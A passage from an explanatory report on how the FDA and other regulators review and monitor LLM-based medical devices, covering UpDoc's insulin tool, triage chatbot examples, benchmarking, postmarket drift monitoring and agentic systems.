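The differences are large, and neither group had severe low blood sugar. However, average fasting glucose rose in the usual-care group, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge could exaggerate the benefit. Participants reported most of the data themselves. The trial also did not compare the assistant with another dosing app, so the improvement may have come from more frequent adjustments rather than the conversation.

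The assistant was not a language model. The researchers finished building and testing it on Amazon's Alexa platform in February 2021, and describe it as "rules based and deterministic." Healthcare IT News nevertheless reported the 81% and 25% figures from UpDoc's 2024 announcement directly after describing the company's use of GPT-4 and MedLM. The trial is fair evidence that frequent, automated dose changes under a doctor's plan can help, but it provides no evidence of how reliably an LLM records what patients tell it. UpDoc did not have to demonstrate that reliability in a clinical study to obtain clearance.

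### Two products that are easy to confuse with authorized chatbots

Aidoc, which makes AI for radiology, has clearances for devices built on a foundation model. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, in December 2024 the FDA cleared Aidoc's tool for detecting rib fractures, and the company later announced this as the first clearance for a device derived from its CARE1 foundation model. Clearances in early 2026 covered tools that look for up to 11 conditions in a single workflow.

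These are triage tools, which flag scans with suspected urgent findings so that a radiologist can read them sooner. They do not converse or write reports. Although the underlying model is broad, the product has a short list of possible outputs, and each flag is either right or wrong. Aidoc can therefore measure sensitivity and specificity for every condition, as the maker of an older image classifier would. Its clearances show that the FDA will authorize a device built on a foundation model, but they give little indication of how the agency would judge open-ended text.

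RecovryAI has a generative AI application for patients that is more like a chatbot but further from reaching the market. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA gave the application a breakthrough designation in March 2026, which gives a developer earlier and more frequent contact with the FDA and priority in review. The designation does not allow RecovryAI to sell the application, and the company still has to show that the product is safe and effective.

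### Mental health chatbots

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee returned to generative AI in November 2025 to consider mental health devices. The FDA had little experience with any kind of AI in this field. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that a study of 1,430 AI devices authorized through December 2025 found none in psychiatry or behavioral health.

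The committee had said in 2024 that a trained human in the loop was essential, but a person who uses a therapy chatbot alone has no such human. UpDoc gets around this problem by having a provider write the treatment plan in advance and using fixed rules to determine the clinical decision. This would be hard to copy in talking therapy, where the conversation is the treatment. A developer could restrict a therapy chatbot to scripted replies, but would then lose most of what a generative model adds.

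Locking the software is also a poorer safeguard in therapy. UpDoc can stop adjusting insulin and send the patient to a doctor whenever an unfamiliar symptom comes up, but patients in therapy routinely raise subjects nobody planned for, and a chatbot that stopped each time would be useless. Ending a conversation with someone who has just mentioned suicide could do harm unless a person took over promptly.

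The benefit is also harder to measure. An insulin product has a glucose target, and a bad reading shows up within days. A therapy chatbot might make users feel better after each conversation while delaying treatment they need, and a short test would miss that delay. A developer would probably need a clinical trial that follows participants for months, with a plan for those in crisis.

### Why so few

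Poor labeling hides some devices that use LLMs, but probably not many chatbots, because a company with an authorized chatbot has a commercial reason to announce it. UpDoc's use of an LLM in a cleared device became widely known six months after clearance, when the company publicized it. A maker that uses an LLM for a minor task inside a larger device has less reason to mention it, and the FDA's list would not necessarily reveal it, so the count of one known device is a minimum.

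A larger part of the explanation is that companies never submit many LLM products, including note-taking tools and general chatbots, to the FDA as devices. They have little reason to seek a clearance that their competitors do without, especially if it would limit what their software may discuss. This explains why LLMs are widely used in health care but nearly absent from the FDA's records. It does not explain why the FDA has authorized no LLM product that openly claims to treat a disease.

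For those products, the lack of a comparable earlier device is a serious obstacle. Of the 1,614 devices in Mesko's count, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo classification and 21 through premarket approval. Over the previous year, the list gained 157 devices by 510(k) and three by each of the other routes. UpDoc could use the 510(k) route because d-Nav already existed and did nearly the same job. A chatbot that diagnoses a wide range of conditions has no obvious counterpart. UpDoc may now serve as the comparison for similar dosing products, but it would not help a company whose model makes the clinical decision itself.

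The cost of clinical evidence is less of an obstacle for products that do have an earlier counterpart. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the devices in that study to registered prospective trials. Three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Most companies with AI devices evidently reached the market without paying for a large trial. UpDoc, which had raised $18 million by June 2026, got its product cleared without testing it clinically. Cost is a more convincing explanation for therapy chatbots and other products that would need De Novo classification or premarket approval, because their makers could not rely as heavily on an earlier device.

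Unclear expectations add to that cost. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA was still asking how to assess risk and test performance in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper with 26 questions. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. UpDoc could proceed before the discussion paper came out because its insulin calculator fitted an existing category. The developer of a therapy chatbot may have to design and pay for a trial without knowing which results the FDA will accept.

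## What regulators have proposed for testing and monitoring generative AI devices

The FDA published its most detailed ideas so far on 18 August 2026, in a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers these ideas would require, according to the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington writes that many companies had expected draft guidance. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance years later, so formal policy on generative AI could also take years.

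The FDA still thinks generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for ordinary software testing, according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

A hypothetical chatbot for symptom triage shows how the FDA's alternatives might work. A user describes symptoms, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions, then advises the user to stay home, see a doctor within a few days or go to an emergency department. The company that sells it uses another firm's LLM. The chatbot is a device because it gives patients recommendations about disease.

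### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software may give non-directive information, direct the user toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act autonomously.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the FDA's examples of different risk levels. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone whether to seek emergency care for chest pain is high risk, even though both are only advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

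The triage chatbot is hard to classify because its users may ask about a rash or chest pain. It can also become more directive during a conversation, for example, first explaining the causes of chest pain and later telling the user to stay home. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should," and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this.

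The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, objects to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default. It says that information for a patient to discuss at a future visit is less risky than advice to change a medication immediately. That is reasonable, but it would not justify treating the triage chatbot as lower-risk, because its users may act on its advice before any clinician sees it.

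Triage advice can be wrong in two directions. Under-escalation keeps someone with an emergency at home. Over-escalation sends people to hospital unnecessarily, which costs money, causes anxiety and may teach users to ignore the chatbot. Suppose 10,000 people use the chatbot in a month and 100 of them have an emergency. Two versions might perform as follows:

| Version | Emergencies detected | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary emergency referrals |
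|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95 | 5 | 990 |
| More cautious | 99 | 1 | 2,970 |

The cautious version finds four more emergencies but also makes 1,980 more unnecessary referrals. A single position on the grid cannot show which version is safer. The Chamber wants the FDA to write objective criteria for placing devices on the grid, with worked examples, and to count the harms of both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals.

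The company also cannot tell from the grid what the FDA would require. Covington notes that the agency has not linked positions on the grid to Classes I, II and III, or to particular amounts of evidence. The Chamber does not want the grid to become an unofficial classification system. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. A gradual scale would reduce that incentive but make the requirements harder to predict.

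### Benchmarking before sale

The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to reviewing these devices before sale, loosely modeled on how clinicians qualify. Examiners do not test a doctor on every possible case, and the agency reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device on every case either. The comparison is limited because a doctor who recognizes one description of a heart attack will probably recognize a slight rewording, but an LLM may not.

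The proposed approach has two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Both would assess the finished product, not the foundation model alone. The law firm WSGR says the device maker's prompts, guardrails and user interface can all affect performance, so the foundation model's test scores are unlikely to establish that the device works.

Benchmarking means testing the device on well-defined, reusable sets of cases outside patient care. Innolitics lists the ten elements the FDA has proposed. Makers would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The right-hand column illustrates how each element could apply to the triage chatbot.

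| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Describe worsening chest pain and time the referral |
| Staying within scope | Pressure the chatbot to prescribe a drug |
| Handling uncertainty | Give symptoms too vague for safe advice |
| Clinical knowledge | Compare advice for pregnant users with current guidelines |
| Gathering information | Leave out a key symptom and see whether the chatbot asks about it |
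| Working with numbers | Enter an impossible heart rate |
| Communication | Check whether users with limited reading skills understand the advice |
| Robustness | Repeat and reword the same case |
| Performance across groups | Compare results for different dialects and ages |
| Agentic skills, if relevant | Make an appointment system fail and see whether the chatbot notices |

A chatbot could pass some of these tests by refusing to answer, so the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure. Makers would set the scoring methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including LLMs used as graders, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

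The problem of test questions ending up in training data came up in 2024. To prevent it, the FDA asks whether qualified outside organizations could hold private test sets. But if the chatbot runs on the model developer's servers, each test sends the questions to that developer, so the testers would need the developer to agree not to train on them.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it may imply a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information and recognizing when to escalate. The two positions are close in practice because the FDA would also choose tests based on the intended use. Lenz similarly thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do.

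### Clinical confirmation and the missing pass mark

Good benchmark results may not carry over to real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, and for the triage chatbot they would test different things:

- **Retrospective evaluation** could use transcripts of past calls to a nurse advice line. Those callers answered the nurse's questions, so the transcripts would not show how well the chatbot chooses its own.
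- **Shadow deployment** is another name for silent testing. A chatbot whose output stays hidden cannot question the patient either.
- **Standardized patients** are trained actors. They can test a full conversation, including one in which the patient mentions chest pain only in passing.
- **Clinician adjudication** asks clinicians to judge how the device handled real cases.
- **A prospective study** follows users from the start, and can show whether they obey the advice and what happens to them.

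The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. For a triage chatbot, only a prospective study would directly measure whether people it tells to stay home come to harm, so omitting it would leave a large gap in the evidence.

The agency also has to decide what to compare the device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes two options: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice." WSGR reports that the FDA also asks about comparing the device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. The choice could decide whether the chatbot passes, because it might miss more emergencies than a panel of doctors would but fewer than people deciding alone at night.

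More fundamentally, Lenz points out that the FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for a device that may keep changing and whose outputs vary. Device makers normally use those requirements to derive acceptance criteria, the results a product must achieve to pass. Lenz says the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing methods. The two versions of the triage chatbot support that view, because the company could measure both perfectly and still not know which one is acceptable.

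### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about some devices' benefits and risks if their makers monitor them more closely after sale. It describes three ways makers could do this: repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or look for drift, meaning a gradual change in the device's performance or in the people using it.

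These methods would differ greatly in how well they catch a silent update. Suppose the LLM's developer changes the model without telling the company, and the triage chatbot now detects 85 emergencies a month instead of 95. Missed emergencies triple from 5 to 15, but total emergency referrals fall only from 1,085 to 1,075. A company that tracked only referrals would probably not notice. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations would see about two emergencies, too few to reveal the change.

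Repeating a benchmark would work much better. In a test with 400 emergency cases, the number of misses would rise from about 20 to 60. But if a company repeated the test every three months, the device could miss about 30 additional emergencies before the company found the problem. Innolitics has suggested rerunning tests every night for this reason. Even then, the benchmark would catch the change only if it included the kinds of cases that the update affected.

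An update that made the chatbot too cautious would be easier to spot. If unnecessary referrals doubled to 1,980, total referrals would nearly double. Simple usage data can therefore reveal over-escalation but not under-escalation. Clinicians could partly correct for this by reviewing more conversations that mention dangerous symptoms.

Once the company finds a change, it needs to know whether it may keep selling the product. The FDA's options range from having the company document the change in its own quality system to requiring authorization before the change takes effect. The company can't get prior authorization for an update it learns about afterward, unless it can keep the old model running. A predetermined change control plan would help only if it covered the update.

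Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly favors requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a premarket study measures only one version in one population, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before its product earns any money. The silent update supports the first point. But monitoring real conversations detects a missed heart attack only after it has happened, while tests with actors posing as patients can reveal the same fault without endangering anyone. Relying more on monitoring after sale therefore makes more sense for advice about rashes than for advice about chest pain.

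It is also uncertain whether the FDA would accept this exchange. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to resolve some questions about a device's effectiveness, but Lenz writes that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow it. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

MedTech Dive reports that companies in an FDA pilot called TEMPO can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot suggests that the FDA has become more willing to experiment, but it is a limited commitment and does not establish what the agency would accept in an ordinary application.

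### Confidential files on foundation models

Device makers cannot find out everything about the foundation models they use, so the FDA asks whether the models' developers could voluntarily give it the missing information in a confidential master file. Device makers could then, with the developer's permission, refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents.

The FDA already runs a master file program for devices. A file on a foundation model could describe its architecture, training data sources, known failures in health care and results for different groups of patients, and could include a promise to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to how a gel capsule maker can give the agency the confidential recipe it needs to review a drug in that capsule (MedTech Dive).

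The file would not authorize the model for any medical use or relieve the chatbot's maker of responsibility. Because the file is secret, it also would not help the maker find and fix a weakness in the model. The promise to announce updates might be the most useful part, if device makers also received the announcements.

The files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose." It asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a developer attract medical customers. That seems plausible for a small developer that specializes in health care, but less so for a large one that earns most of its revenue elsewhere.

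### Systems that take action

The FDA asks separately about agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps and may use other software. An agentic triage chatbot, for example, might book a clinic visit or call an ambulance. According to Hall Render, care coordination and patient outreach may fall outside device law, but a system that takes clinically significant action could fall under it. Booking a routine appointment would therefore probably not be a device function, but deciding whether to call an ambulance probably would be.

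Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of five steps succeeds 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds only about 90% of the time. The FDA proposes testing whether an agent detects when a tool fails and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Waiting for approval can cause harm in an emergency, such as when an ambulance can't be sent until a nurse approves it. Covington notes that the agency proposes no separate framework for agentic systems and instead asks whether they need more evaluation and oversight.

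### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA also asked how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the work of monitoring. Patients, health care providers and device companies all submitted comments on the FDA's paper (Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

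Providers have an interest in avoiding this responsibility, but their argument is strong for silent updates, which a hospital is even less likely to detect than the device maker. Their argument is weaker for problems that depend on local patients or on how staff use the device. The American Medical Association calls more generally for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation (AMA).

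Device makers and patients disagreed when the FDA earlier asked for comments on monitoring AI devices in general. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers wanted the FDA to use its existing controls. Individual companies sounded more welcoming of the 2026 paper. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's Sharif Vakili praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules.

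Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. The FDA's proposals would not provide this because they apply only to medical devices.

Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. She also said the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. That appears to conflict with UpDoc's clearance, unless the agency does not count a product whose language model handles only the conversation. The FDA's device center also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing this fiscal year.

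### Rules outside the United States

In January 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidelines on the approval and review of generative AI devices. They explain which products the ministry regards as generative AI devices and what applicants should submit to show safety and performance. A company with a triage chatbot could use these guidelines to prepare its application in South Korea, but in the United States it would still have to ask the FDA what evidence to collect.

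The UK's MHRA has concentrated on trials with individual products. Its AI Airlock program lets companies and the regulator work through difficult cases together before the regulator sets general rules. The first group included software that uses generative AI to draft the conclusions of radiology reports. The program gives the MHRA practical evidence about testing methods, but only for the few products it selects.

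Under European Union device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by a notified body, an independent organization that assesses products before sale. The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need this review as high-risk and adds duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

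The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. This requirement goes further than the FDA's master files, which would be voluntary and would keep the information from device makers. But the documentation does not have to cover medical performance, so the maker of a triage chatbot would still have to test that itself.

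The IMDRF's April 2026 draft, including its advice on choosing a model supplier, would not bind national regulators.
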